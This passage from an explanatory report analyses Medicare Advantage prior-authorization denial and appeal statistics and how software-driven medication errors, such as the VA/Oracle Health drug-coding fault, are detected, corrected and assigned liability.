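Insurers reversed more denials per request for rehabilitation than for nursing facilities, even though nursing-facility denials had by far the highest overturn rate on appeal. They reversed a similar share of all denials for each type of care, but they denied rehabilitation requests much more often. Out of 10,000 rehabilitation requests, insurers would deny 5,400 and later reverse about 720 of those denials, compared with 205 reversals per 10,000 nursing-facility requests. An insurer or regulator that ranked problems by overturn rate alone would wrongly prioritize nursing-facility denials.

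A wrong denial delays care even if it is later reversed. KFF reports that a first denial delayed the requested care by an average of five to six days, which patients may have spent in the hospital, paying by the day.

### naviHealth and the other contractors

Half of the nursing-facility requests went to naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose prediction tool is at issue in the Lokken lawsuit. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that its own members appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

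These figures are a good reason to investigate naviHealth's first reviews, but they don't establish whether its software caused the denials. Its 97% reversal rate is only slightly above the 95% for all 19 insurers, so almost automatic reversal is not unique to naviHealth. Its higher denial rate may be more informative. Out of 5,000 requests, naviHealth would deny about 700 and the other contractors about 450.

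Differences between groups of patients can also point to errors. The insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. The reason may be innocent, since Medicare pays for skilled nursing and therapy but not for long-term help with washing and dressing, and reviewers may have thought that more of the nursing home residents needed only help of that sort. Or reviewers may have assumed this without reading the file. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* notes that for-profit insurers also denied more nursing-facility requests than non-profit ones (13% against 8%).

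A fair comparison of two contractors' denial rates has to account for differences between their patients. An insurer could do this by sending the same 200 files to both. If one denied 28 and the other 18, differences between patients couldn't explain the gap, and physicians could review the files on which the contractors disagreed.

The HHS inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general's office lists it as open. CMS has a voluntary pilot for collecting more detailed data and expects to require this data starting in 2027, but KFF says the results won't be available for several years.

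### Why the national figures don't form a trend

A comparison of two sets of national KFF figures on Medicare Advantage suggests that denials rose sharply in a year while appeals succeeded less often.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not available |
| Appealed denials reversed | 80.7% | 67% |
| Requests covered | All | Standard requests only |
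| Insurers covered | All that report to CMS | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| How KFF combined insurers | By number of requests | By number of members |

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses counts that insurers send to CMS. It reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials and left the other 3.6 million or more unchallenged. They won roughly 380,000 appeals, equal to 9% of all denials.

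The 2025 figures come from percentages that the 2024 CMS rule required insurers to post on their websites for the first time. Insurers reported urgent and standard requests separately, and they denied 10% of the urgent ones. Most insurers didn't post the number of requests, so KFF weighted each company by its membership.

Weighting insurers' denial rates by membership instead of by number of requests can raise the average even when no decisions change. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. If each had a million members, together they would have denied 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4%. Weighting the two companies' rates by membership gives (12.8% + 4.2%) ÷ 2 = 8.5%.

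The overturn rates have the same problem. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% of appealed denials in 2025. Its members rarely appeal (they challenged 1.6% of denials in 2024), but weighting by membership makes its rate count as much as if they appealed as often as other insurers' members. The 2024 figure also counts partial reversals. CMS apparently didn't tell insurers until early 2026 that the new metric should include every level of appeal, so some may have left out independent reviews.

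Denials may still have increased. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of all requests in 2024 and 17% of standard requests in 2025. But the size of any real increase is unclear, because only the 2024 figure includes urgent requests and KFF calculated the 2025 figure by weighting UnitedHealth's separate Medicare contracts by membership.

Comparisons of reversal rates between types of insurance also need care. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed standard denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that automatic independent review makes Medicare Advantage plans look more closely at the first appeal. If so, the lower rates elsewhere may mean that more wrong denials go uncorrected there.

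### Drugs are missing from the public figures

Joan's denial would not appear in the new public metrics, because the rule that created them excludes prescription drugs. CMS proposed in 2026 that insurers report drug requests separately. KFF notes that the proposal wouldn't apply to Medicare's own drug plans, which have other reporting duties. It also wouldn't cover self-funded employer plans, for which no public data exist, or require results for each type of service.

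Medicare's drug plans do have to keep better records of individual decisions. The rule for 2027, most of which applies from January 1 of that year according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026), covers both formal coverage decisions and claims that the plan settles while the patient is at the pharmacy. Mondaq lists what a plan must document where it applies:

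- when the request arrived and who sent it
- whom the plan contacted to verify it, and what they asked and answered
- the diagnosis, if coverage depends on it
- messages and other information that the plan relied on
- the final decision

For a patient like Joan in a Medicare drug plan, such a record could show that the plan looked for a metformin claim but never asked the doctor about earlier treatment. An auditor could then search for other denials where the plan skipped that question.

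But CMS wrote the rule mainly to check that Medicare pays for drugs correctly, and CMS told plans to document the information they already collect when they approve coverage. That makes the records more useful for finding wrong approvals than wrong denials. The listed items don't include a software recommendation, although a plan that relied on one would arguably have to record it as other information used in the decision.

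### Finding errors that nobody appealed

The most direct way to estimate how many denials are wrong is to take a random sample and have qualified reviewers decide the cases again. The inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage in the 2022 report. Investigators sampled 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, all issued by 15 large insurers during the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

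A federal report estimated that 13% of the prior authorization requests that 15 Medicare Advantage insurers denied in one week met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the estimate as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 denials. At that rate, the insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests over the year.

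In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or about 6%, according to HHS OIG. The random sample suggests that at least twice as many denials were wrong as appeals corrected, although the two sets of figures cover slightly different years and insurers. The sample also shows that the overturn rate among appealed denials can overstate how often denials are wrong. Insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, but that does not mean three-quarters of all denials were wrong.

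Some denials in the sample were wrong because insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, when Medicare's rules had no such condition. Others were wrong because insurers asked for documents when the file already contained enough evidence. Of the payment requests that insurers refused, 18% met both Medicare's and the insurer's rules. Most of these were refused because a person overlooked something or the insurer had programmed its system incorrectly. Programming errors matter more than their share of the sample suggests, because the system will repeat them on every similar claim until someone fixes them.

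The inspector general doesn't describe the review as blind, and reviewers who know they are checking denials may look for reasons to disagree. An insurer can avoid this by mixing some approved requests into its second reviews and hiding the original decisions from the reviewers. Such reviews are affordable. If an insurer re-examined 400 random denials and found that 13% were wrong, the 95% margin of error would be a little over three percentage points. If each denial took 15 minutes to review and physicians' time cost $150 an hour, the total would be $15,000, plus the cost of reviewing the approved requests.

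Random samples are less useful for finding a rare fault. If a faulty rule affects 1 denial in 500, a sample of 400 denials has a 45% chance of containing no affected cases. To find such faults, an insurer needs a log that records, for each decision, the software's version and output, the criterion the software marked as unmet, what the reviewer saw, the final decision and the result of any appeal.

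Suppose the log lists 1,000 requests that the insurer denied with the reason "no metformin claim." Patients who had joined within the past year received 300 of those denials and appealed 40, and the insurer reversed 36. Longer-standing members received 700 and appealed 80, and the insurer reversed 24. The overall reversal rate of 50% hides the difference between 90% for newer members and 30% for longer-standing ones. That difference suggests that the rule fails for people whose earlier claims are with another insurer.

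Regulators mostly can't make such comparisons, because national data don't show whether software was involved in a decision. According to KFF, a bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

### Why agreement with past reviewers is a weak test

Companies that sell prior authorization software often measure its errors by comparing its answers with those of human reviewers. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane tested their own company's system on 7,166 real requests covering 27 medical guidelines in a March 2026 preprint, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. The system combines language models with fixed logic and recommends either approval or escalation to a person, never denial. Licensed nurses reviewed the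 same documents and chose between the same two options.

The system disagreed with the nurses in about 6% of cases. The rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The gaps were equally small between age groups and between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or marketplace plans. The result for race was inconclusive because only 920 files recorded it. After adjustment for differences in the guidelines and other factors, the gap could have been more than five percentage points in either direction.

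This is a reasonable test of whether the system behaves consistently, and Selvaraj and colleagues are right that equal approval rates would be a poor standard of fairness, since medical needs differ between groups. But the 6% combines wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money, with unnecessary escalations, which make patients wait. Because the system doesn't deny requests, the figure also can't show how often patients later received a wrong denial.

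The larger problem is that the nurses' decisions count as the correct answers. If nurses are wrong in 10% of cases, a system that copied them perfectly would also be wrong 10% of the time but score no errors, while a system that was always right would score a 10% error rate. If the nurses also escalated too many requests from one group of patients, a system that learned to do the same would pass the fairness test. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may be inconsistent or biased.

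The nurses also worked from the same documents as the system. In Joan's case, the nurse and the system would both have found no sign of metformin, and the test would have recorded a correct escalation. A better standard would be blind decisions by two or three physicians, with a call to the doctor's office when evidence is missing. That would be too expensive for 7,166 cases but feasible for a few hundred, especially if the sample includes denials that the insurer later reversed.

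### Correcting every affected case

When Joan wins her appeal, the insurer pays for her semaglutide. Correcting the fault in its software takes more work, and until that happens, the software will make the same mistake with the next new member.

First, the insurer has to stop the faulty rule or model from affecting new requests. In the meantime, it can send those requests to human reviewers, provided they know about the fault and don't simply confirm the old result. Next, it has to find everyone affected since the fault began. In the earlier example, that means all 300 new members, including the 260 who never appealed. It should also search for rejected pharmacy claims that nobody followed up, because some patients will have given up before their doctor sent a request.

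Then someone has to decide the cases again with the right evidence. If the old files still lack the metformin history, rerunning the corrected software on them won't be enough, so the insurer has to contact the doctors. The insurer should refund patients who bought the drug themselves. Others may have changed treatment or become sicker, and a retroactive approval helps them only if their doctor hears about it. The notice should say that the earlier denial was wrong and explain what the patient can do now. The insurer should also relabel the wrong denials before it uses the files to train another model.

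Authorities have required insurers to have past denials reviewed again, though the best-known examples involve coverage criteria and human reviewers, not AI. In 2014, New York's attorney general settled with the insurer EmblemHealth over denials of mental health and addiction treatment. EmblemHealth had to change its review process and submit past denials to an independent reviewer. The state estimated that members could recover more than $31 million.

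In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, a federal judge in California ordered the company in 2020 to decide about 67,000 mental health and addiction claims again, after finding that its guidelines were stricter than the patients' plans allowed. An appeals court reversed that order in 2023, partly because the class could include people whose claims had failed for other reasons. A log of the exact criterion behind each denial would make it much easier to separate those people from patients denied because of the guidelines, so an insurer facing lawsuits has a reason not to keep such a log unless regulators require it.

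Regulators can also prevent wrong denials by removing prior authorization requirements, although this doesn't reopen past denials. KFF reports that Massachusetts examined its insurers' prior authorization data in 2025, including data on drugs, and then prohibited prior authorization for many in-network services. These included services that insurers nearly always approved, such as physical therapy.

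### Do AI-drafted appeals help?

Software that drafts appeals could help correct many more denials by making appeals easier to file. The nursing-facility figures are the best argument for it, because patients and doctors appealed fewer than one denial in five and nearly always won. A program that finds the right criterion, quotes the chart and fills in the address could help a clinic that has no time to write letters, or a patient who doesn't know where to start.

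There is little direct evidence on whether these tools help patients win appeals, and no controlled trial appears to have tested it. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024, and as far as anyone knows, most of those appeals were made without such tools. If a company advertised that 80% of its customers' appeals succeed, that rate would be no better. Awan and Raza's tests of AI-written requests for approval suggest that a draft may explain the medical history well and still lack a billing code. An invented fact could do more damage. If a letter says that Joan took metformin for six months and the clinic's note says six weeks, the insurer has a reason to doubt the rest of the letter.

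Medicare Advantage data through 2024 don't show the flood of weak appeals that insurers mainly worry about now that chatbots make appeal letters easy to write. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. The number of appeals grew by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, but only because insurers denied more requests. A later surge would be hard to see because the new public metrics don't require insurers to report how many appeals they received.

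Insurers might be able to manage even a large increase in appeals. If Medicare Advantage appeals doubled from their 2024 level, insurers would have about 470,000 more to decide each year. This would cost about $35 million if each appeal took a physician half an hour at $150 an hour, or roughly $1 for each of the 33 million members. If only 30% of the extra appeals succeeded, about 140,000 more patients would have their denials reversed.

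The extra work would not fall evenly, though. A small insurer or an independent reviewer could build up a backlog, and urgent cases might wait behind appeal letters that a program wrote in seconds. Insurers might also respond by using software to screen appeals, and patients would then lose the fresh human review that an appeal is meant to provide. For denials like Joan's, asking the doctor one question before the first decision would take less work than using either program.

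## How are automated medication errors found and corrected?

When software introduces a wrong dose, someone may notice it at a later check, after the patient complains or during a deliberate search. But a plausible wrong dose can pass every routine check, because most of them compare the drug with an order that is already wrong. Correcting one prescription is usually simple, but it is much harder to find everyone else exposed to the same fault. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not done so more than eight months after discovering a fault that affected about 120,000 patients.

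### One wrong direction, check by check

Suppose Joan Pruitt takes a 5 mg glipizide tablet twice a day. Her doctor starts her on semaglutide and halves the glipizide to one tablet a day. A program that turns the doctor's note into pharmacy directions mistakenly copies the old directions, so the pharmacy receives "one tablet twice a day." That is a normal dose, and it matches all of Joan's earlier refills.

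| Check | What it compares | Likely result in Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's final check | Label and tablets with the order | Everything matches, unless the pharmacist asks why the dose hasn't changed |
| Barcode scan | Product with the order | The scan succeeds, because 5 mg glipizide is the right tablet |
| Counseling | Label with what the patient expects | Joan may say her doctor told her to take one a day |
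| Administration | In a hospital, the patient, drug and dose with the order; at home, the label with the patient's memory | A nurse would give the second tablet, but Joan might question it |
| Patient's own report | How she feels now with how she felt before | She may report shaking and sweating but blame the new injection |
| Follow-up visit | Blood sugar and actual use with the doctor's plan | The doctor can find the error, possibly weeks later |

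Scanning a barcode confirms that the product matches the order, so it can't detect an error in the order itself. Counseling can, because the patient knows what her doctor told her, but only if the pharmacist asks how she expects to take the drug instead of reading her the label, which would repeat the error.

Some evidence suggests that pharmacists catch errors through conversation that they don't catch by reviewing orders. In *A prospective, multicenter study of pharmacist activities resulting in medication error interception* (2012), pharmacists in four US emergency departments recorded 364 intercepted errors over 1,000 hours, 51% of them caught during consultations and 35% during order review. The study counted only intercepted errors, so it can't show how many each activity missed.

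Sometimes the patient is the first to notice a medication error. Otago Daily Times' *Endometriosis patient mistakenly given antidepressant* describes a case in New Zealand where a technician picked sertraline instead of cyproterone, a drug for the woman's pelvic pain. The pharmacist's final check missed the mistake. The woman fainted and needed several doctor's visits, and she reported the error to the pharmacy herself. Vanessa Caldwell, the deputy health commissioner, said the pharmacist would have caught it by checking whether the drug suited the patient's condition.

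A check also has to come before the patient gets the drug. At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, pharmacists had verified only 63% of emergency department antibiotic orders before a nurse gave the dose, according to *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*. After the hospital reorganized the pharmacists' queue, the share rose to 93%, and patients still received their first intravenous antibiotic about 50 minutes after the order. The researchers didn't collect data on errors, so the benefit to patients is unknown.

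Several checks can fail together if each person assumes that someone else has looked. In August 2026, four joint-replacement patients at a Nashville hospital received potassium phosphate instead of a local anesthetic, an error that began with a technician rather than with software. RedState's *'Something Bad is Going to Happen'* (2026), a conservative news site's article relaying the state's findings, reports that the vial wouldn't scan properly and the system allowed a bypass. A second technician labeled the syringes without checking the vials, and the pharmacist's final verification took about 29 seconds. Kraus's *State investigation into drug mix-up at Nashville hospital pharmacy* (2026) reports that the hospital received three citations for "immediate jeopardy," a finding that patients are at risk of serious harm.

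### Why software errors repeat

A wrong number in a dose table affects every order for that drug, whereas a pharmacist who misreads a label makes one mistake. A programming error affects every similar insurance claim in much the same way. Because these repeated errors share a cause, someone who finds it can stop them all at once and search for everyone affected.

In May 2021, hospitals in South Australia found that their electronic record system sometimes duplicated the last digit of a dose. For example, 10 mg could appear as 100 mg and 15 mg as 155 mg, according to a staff memo quoted in the nurses' union notice *Sunrise computer glitch a serious risk* (ANMF (SA Branch), 2021). The error occurred before the doctor submitted the order, so a barcode scan would have compared the drug with the wrong dose.

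A wrong dose of 100 mg may be harder to notice than one of 155 mg, which looks odd. The union's state secretary pointed out that a tenfold dose can still be within the normal range for some drugs, according to Keane's *Health boss unsure how many patients impacted by dosage bungle*. The state's health chief knew of no harm at that point, but he couldn't say how many patients had received wrong doses or how long the fault had lasted. In June, the health minister told the Parliament of South Australia that the fault was intermittent. A brief test could therefore easily have missed it.

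Faults can also appear in software that worked well at first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new software releases, clinical recommendations and hospital policies among the causes of faulty alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a drug enters the body. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream, so a skin cream could set off a warning meant for tablets.

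Pharmacies may still be safer with software than without it. *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (Marshall, 2026) reports on a publicly funded British study in which well-integrated digital tools significantly reduced errors. But software that prevents many individual slips can also introduce a rarer error that affects far more people.

### A fault that reached 120,000 patients' records

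The best-documented case involves ordinary software, not AI. In 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began replacing its electronic record system with one from Oracle Health (then called Cerner). By 2023, five sites used the new system and 166 medical centers still used the old one. A shared database let doctors using the old system check a new prescription against drugs and allergies recorded elsewhere. The database identified each drug by a number.

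*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2024) describes a coding error that could give different drugs the same number in the shared database when VA's mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together for a patient. Patients received the right drugs, and the new system's records were correct. But the safety check at a site still using the old system could misidentify an anticoagulant as, for example, a blood pressure drug, and a doctor there who prescribed something that interacts with anticoagulants might get no warning.

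The fault lasted nearly two and a half years. On March 31, 2023, a prescriber at an old site received a warning about an interaction that didn't exist. Staff recognized the alert was wrong, and VA's specialists traced the cause the same day. The discovery was partly luck, because a false warning gives someone a reason to investigate, while a missing warning usually goes unnoticed. If the prescriber had dismissed it as another useless alert, the fault might have continued.

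Oracle Health corrected the code within a week, but only for new prescriptions. About 120,000 patients still had wrong data in December 2023, and about 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at old sites. VA didn't know whether any of them had been harmed. It dropped its request for Oracle Health to resend corrected data, because the remaining wrong prescriptions would expire by April 2024.

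The investigation found other faults that left drug and allergy information missing, duplicated or wrong. VA couldn't identify the patients affected, so it treated all of the roughly 250,000 people with a prescription or recorded allergy at a new site as at risk. In one case, wrong medication data influenced the care of a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency. Doctors at an old site did not prescribe a lifesaving treatment when the patient was admitted.

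Before launch, Oracle Health tested whether information traveled from the new system to the database. VA wrote the test plan, which didn't check whether the information was accurate when doctors at the old sites used it. A better test would have sent several prescriptions together through the mail-order pharmacy and checked the warnings at an old site.

### How many prescriptions should someone check?

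Suppose a fault affects 100 of 50,000 prescriptions. If reviewers examine a random share q of all prescriptions and recognize every error they see, the chance of missing a fault that affects k prescriptions is about

(1 − q)ᵏ

With a 1% sample, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If reviewers recognize only half of the errors, q is in effect halved.

| Prescriptions affected | Random sample | Chance of missing the fault | Chance if reviewers recognize half the errors |
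|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (500) | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% (5,000) | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1% (500) | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 10% (5,000) | 59% | 77% |

Reviewers may also mistake the first error they find for an isolated slip. Finding two or more would be a better sign of a pattern, but if 100 prescriptions are affected, a 1% sample has only about a 26% chance of including that many.

Reviewing prescriptions for high-risk drugs first changes these odds. If 2,000 of the 50,000 prescriptions are for such drugs, a pharmacy that can review 5,000 could check all of them and 3,000 of the other 48,000. Reviewers will then examine all five affected prescriptions if they are for high-risk drugs. But if all five are for other drugs, the chance that reviewers miss all five rises from 59% to 72%. The pharmacy accepts this because those errors should do less harm.

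Estimating the total number of errors from a weighted sample requires a correction. If reviewers find four errors among the high-risk drugs and three among the other 3,000 reviewed prescriptions, the estimate for all prescriptions is 4 + 3 × 16 = 52, because each reviewed prescription in the second group represents 16. Scaling up seven errors in 5,000 without this correction would give 70.

The pharmacy could also check a larger sample in the weeks after a software update. Another method is to look for orders that differ from the usual pattern. The review *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes a study by Segal and colleagues in which a system of this kind detected medication errors with few false alarms and led doctors to change orders. Such a system would flag an unusual dose more readily than Joan's ordinary one.

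A silent trial can find some faults before they reach patients. The new version of the software processes real prescriptions, but the pharmacy only records its output and keeps using the current version. If the two versions disagreed on 600 of 50,000 prescriptions, reviewing all 600 at five minutes each would take 50 hours. This review would reveal a fault that affects only five prescriptions, provided the current version handles those five correctly. Reviewing a random 10% sample of all 50,000 would take more than 400 hours and have a 59% chance of missing the same fault.

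A silent trial won't find mistakes that both versions make. It also can't show whether pharmacists will notice the new version's errors once they start relying on it, or whether they will misunderstand a button on the screen.

### Reporting errors outside the pharmacy

An organization that receives reports from many pharmacies is more likely to notice a pattern of errors than a single pharmacy, which may see one strange dose and treat it as a slip. In the United States, health professionals and patients can report medication errors to the nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices or to the FDA's MedWatch program. These reports are mostly voluntary. Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but some software that supports a professional's decision is not legally a device.

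In 2012, the federal health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. That estimate is now old and covers all kinds of harm, not just medication errors. In India, fear of blame and legal consequences discourages staff from reporting their own errors, according to Rai in *One in three patients at risk from medication errors, study finds*.

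Under-reporting limits detection in the same way as a small sample. If one patient in ten notices a wrong dose, and one in ten of those cases is reported, reports cover 1% of the errors. A fault that affects 100 people then has about a 37% chance of producing no report. Reports are also not a random sample of errors, because severe or obvious errors are more likely to be reported than an omitted warning.

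Staff may also stop reporting if nothing happens afterward. According to RedState, a former nurse at the Nashville hospital said she rarely heard back about the incident reports she filed. State investigators separately found that the hospital's leaders had failed to ensure that medication errors were investigated promptly. After the drug mix-up, the *Joint Statement* (2026) from two pharmacists' associations, ASHP and APhA, supported open reporting and opposed criminal punishment for medication errors.

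There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of medication errors involving AI. A pharmacist who reports wrong directions on a prescription often can't tell whether a doctor or a program wrote them. Finding software's part in an error may require rereading the reports. The VA Office of Inspector General analyzed 566 pharmacy safety reports from VA's Columbus, Ohio, facility and found that problems with using the new record system contributed to 374 of them (66%). The facility had classified none of the 374 as causing major harm.

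A useful report of an AI error would include the doctor's original text and the same software details as an insurer's decision log. Without these details, an investigator may correct the dose but never examine the program.

### Correcting the error, in order

The first patient's safety comes before the investigation, but someone should also stop the fault as soon as there is good reason to suspect it. The table applies the steps to Joan's glipizide. Work is divided by who usually has the necessary information and authority, though contracts or local rules may change this.

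| Step | What it involves | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect the patient | Confirm the right dose, tell Joan and check for low blood sugar | Pharmacist and prescriber |
| 2. Stop the faulty function | Turn off automatic directions and have staff enter them | Pharmacy at its own site; vendor for all customers |
| 3. Trace others affected | Find every dose change after which the program reused old directions | Vendor supplies logs; pharmacy identifies patients |
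| 4. Tell patients and prescribers | Explain the error, the risk and what to do now | Pharmacy, with prescribers for anyone who may need treatment |
| 5. Correct the record | Replace the wrong directions in every system that received them | Pharmacy and prescriber; vendor for copied data |
| 6. Repair and retest | Fix the program and run it on the prescriptions it got wrong | Vendor, with a separate test by the pharmacy |
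| 7. Watch for recurrence | Check every dose change for a period, then a sample | Pharmacy and vendor |

Stopping a faulty function can create another risk if the function also does something useful. VA told doctors at old sites to check for drug interactions by hand when they treated patients from new sites. Many veterans take 10 to 20 drugs or more, so adding a drug could require comparing it with 20 others. VA's leaders had no process to confirm that staff had received these instructions or followed them.

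Errors are easiest to trace when the system records each affected action. In Columbus, nurses unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 medication orders by pressing a button labeled "complete," which they thought finished their review of the patient's drug list. The facility reviewed the canceled orders, which affected nearly 550 patients.

Tracing an error made by a language model may take more than a search for one faulty rule, because the model can make the same kind of mistake in differently worded directions. If it misreads "half a tablet," the vendor should search for every direction that includes a fraction of a tablet.

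Reviews of an error should start with the patients who can still avoid harm. InDaily's *Glitch causes SA baby due date errors* (2024) describes a fault that changed due dates in more than 1,700 pregnant women's records in South Australia. Most of the women had already given birth when the health department announced the fault. Midwives reviewed all 111 who were still pregnant and found that the fault had not affected them.

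VA did much worse at informing patients. It drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" with how its record systems communicated and asked patients to bring their medicines to appointments. The letter didn't explain the risk of harm, and the plan for sending it didn't include a date or a person responsible. One VA leader told the inspector general that avoiding the term "large-scale disclosure" would let VA send fewer letters and avoid notifying Congress and the media. The inspector general found that VA had not made a disclosure to a large group of patients, contrary to its own policy.

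Clinicians can also fail to disclose an error they know about. SBS's *SA chemo bungle a 'serious failure'* reports that a typographical error led two Australian hospitals to give ten cancer patients too little chemotherapy. An inquiry found that staff had not told the patients or management about the error.

Repairs can take much longer than the first response. Columbus staff asked VA to disable the "complete" button for nurses. The button was still active in August 2023, about seven months after staff reported the problem, because VA had to test whether removing it would affect other work. In the meantime, the facility retrained staff and monitored a report for new cases.

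VA is now extending the new system to more hospitals. *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that VA had not fully implemented 32 of the inspector general's recommendations about the system as it prepared to resume the rollout in April 2026. In August, Representative Baumgartner (2026) wrote to VA welcoming its progress but saying that several significant recommendations remained unresolved. The unresolved recommendations concern the system as a whole, so they don't establish that the pharmacy faults remain.

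### Who is liable?

Legal responsibility is clearest when a professional skips a check that would have caught the error. In the New Zealand case, the technician picked the wrong drug, but Caldwell held the pharmacist ultimately responsible for the final check. A pharmacist who released a drug that plainly didn't match the prescription would have a weak defense even if software had chosen the drug. Joan's pharmacist would have a stronger defense, because the order was plausible and matched her earlier refills. Joan's lawyer could still argue that the pharmacist should have questioned an unchanged glipizide dose when semaglutide appeared.

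The doctor's liability depends on what the doctor could see. If the program displayed the wrong directions for approval and the doctor signed without reading them, that might be negligent. If the program changed the directions after the doctor signed, the case against the vendor would be much stronger.

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, separates errors that a screen's design encourages from errors in the software itself. VA had both kinds. A vendor could argue that the errors with the "complete" button happened because nurses misused the product or the hospital trained them badly, but it couldn't argue this about the wrong drug numbers, which no doctor or nurse had entered.

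Responsibility can also be split between vendors. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Allscripts, which made South Australia's record system, said its technology had not caused the duplicated digits. *Microsoft RemoteApp pinged for causing dosage duplication error in SA EMR* (McDonald, 2021) reports that the suspected cause was a known fault in Microsoft's RemoteApp, a feature for running programs remotely. An injured patient might have had to sue the hospital and both companies to find out which was responsible.

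U.S. courts have not settled when medical software counts as a product. If a court does treat it as one, a patient may be able to recover damages for a defect without proving that the vendor was careless. Vendors can argue that a trained professional was supposed to catch the error, but that argument is less convincing if nobody reviews the prescription first, as the later phases of Utah's pilot would allow. Contracts may shift costs between the vendor and the pharmacy, but they don't usually remove an injured patient's right to sue.

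The European Union's new product liability rules expressly treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients must still prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too hard to obtain. In a case like Joan's, the most important evidence would be the doctor's original note, because without it she might be unable to prove that the program changed her directions.
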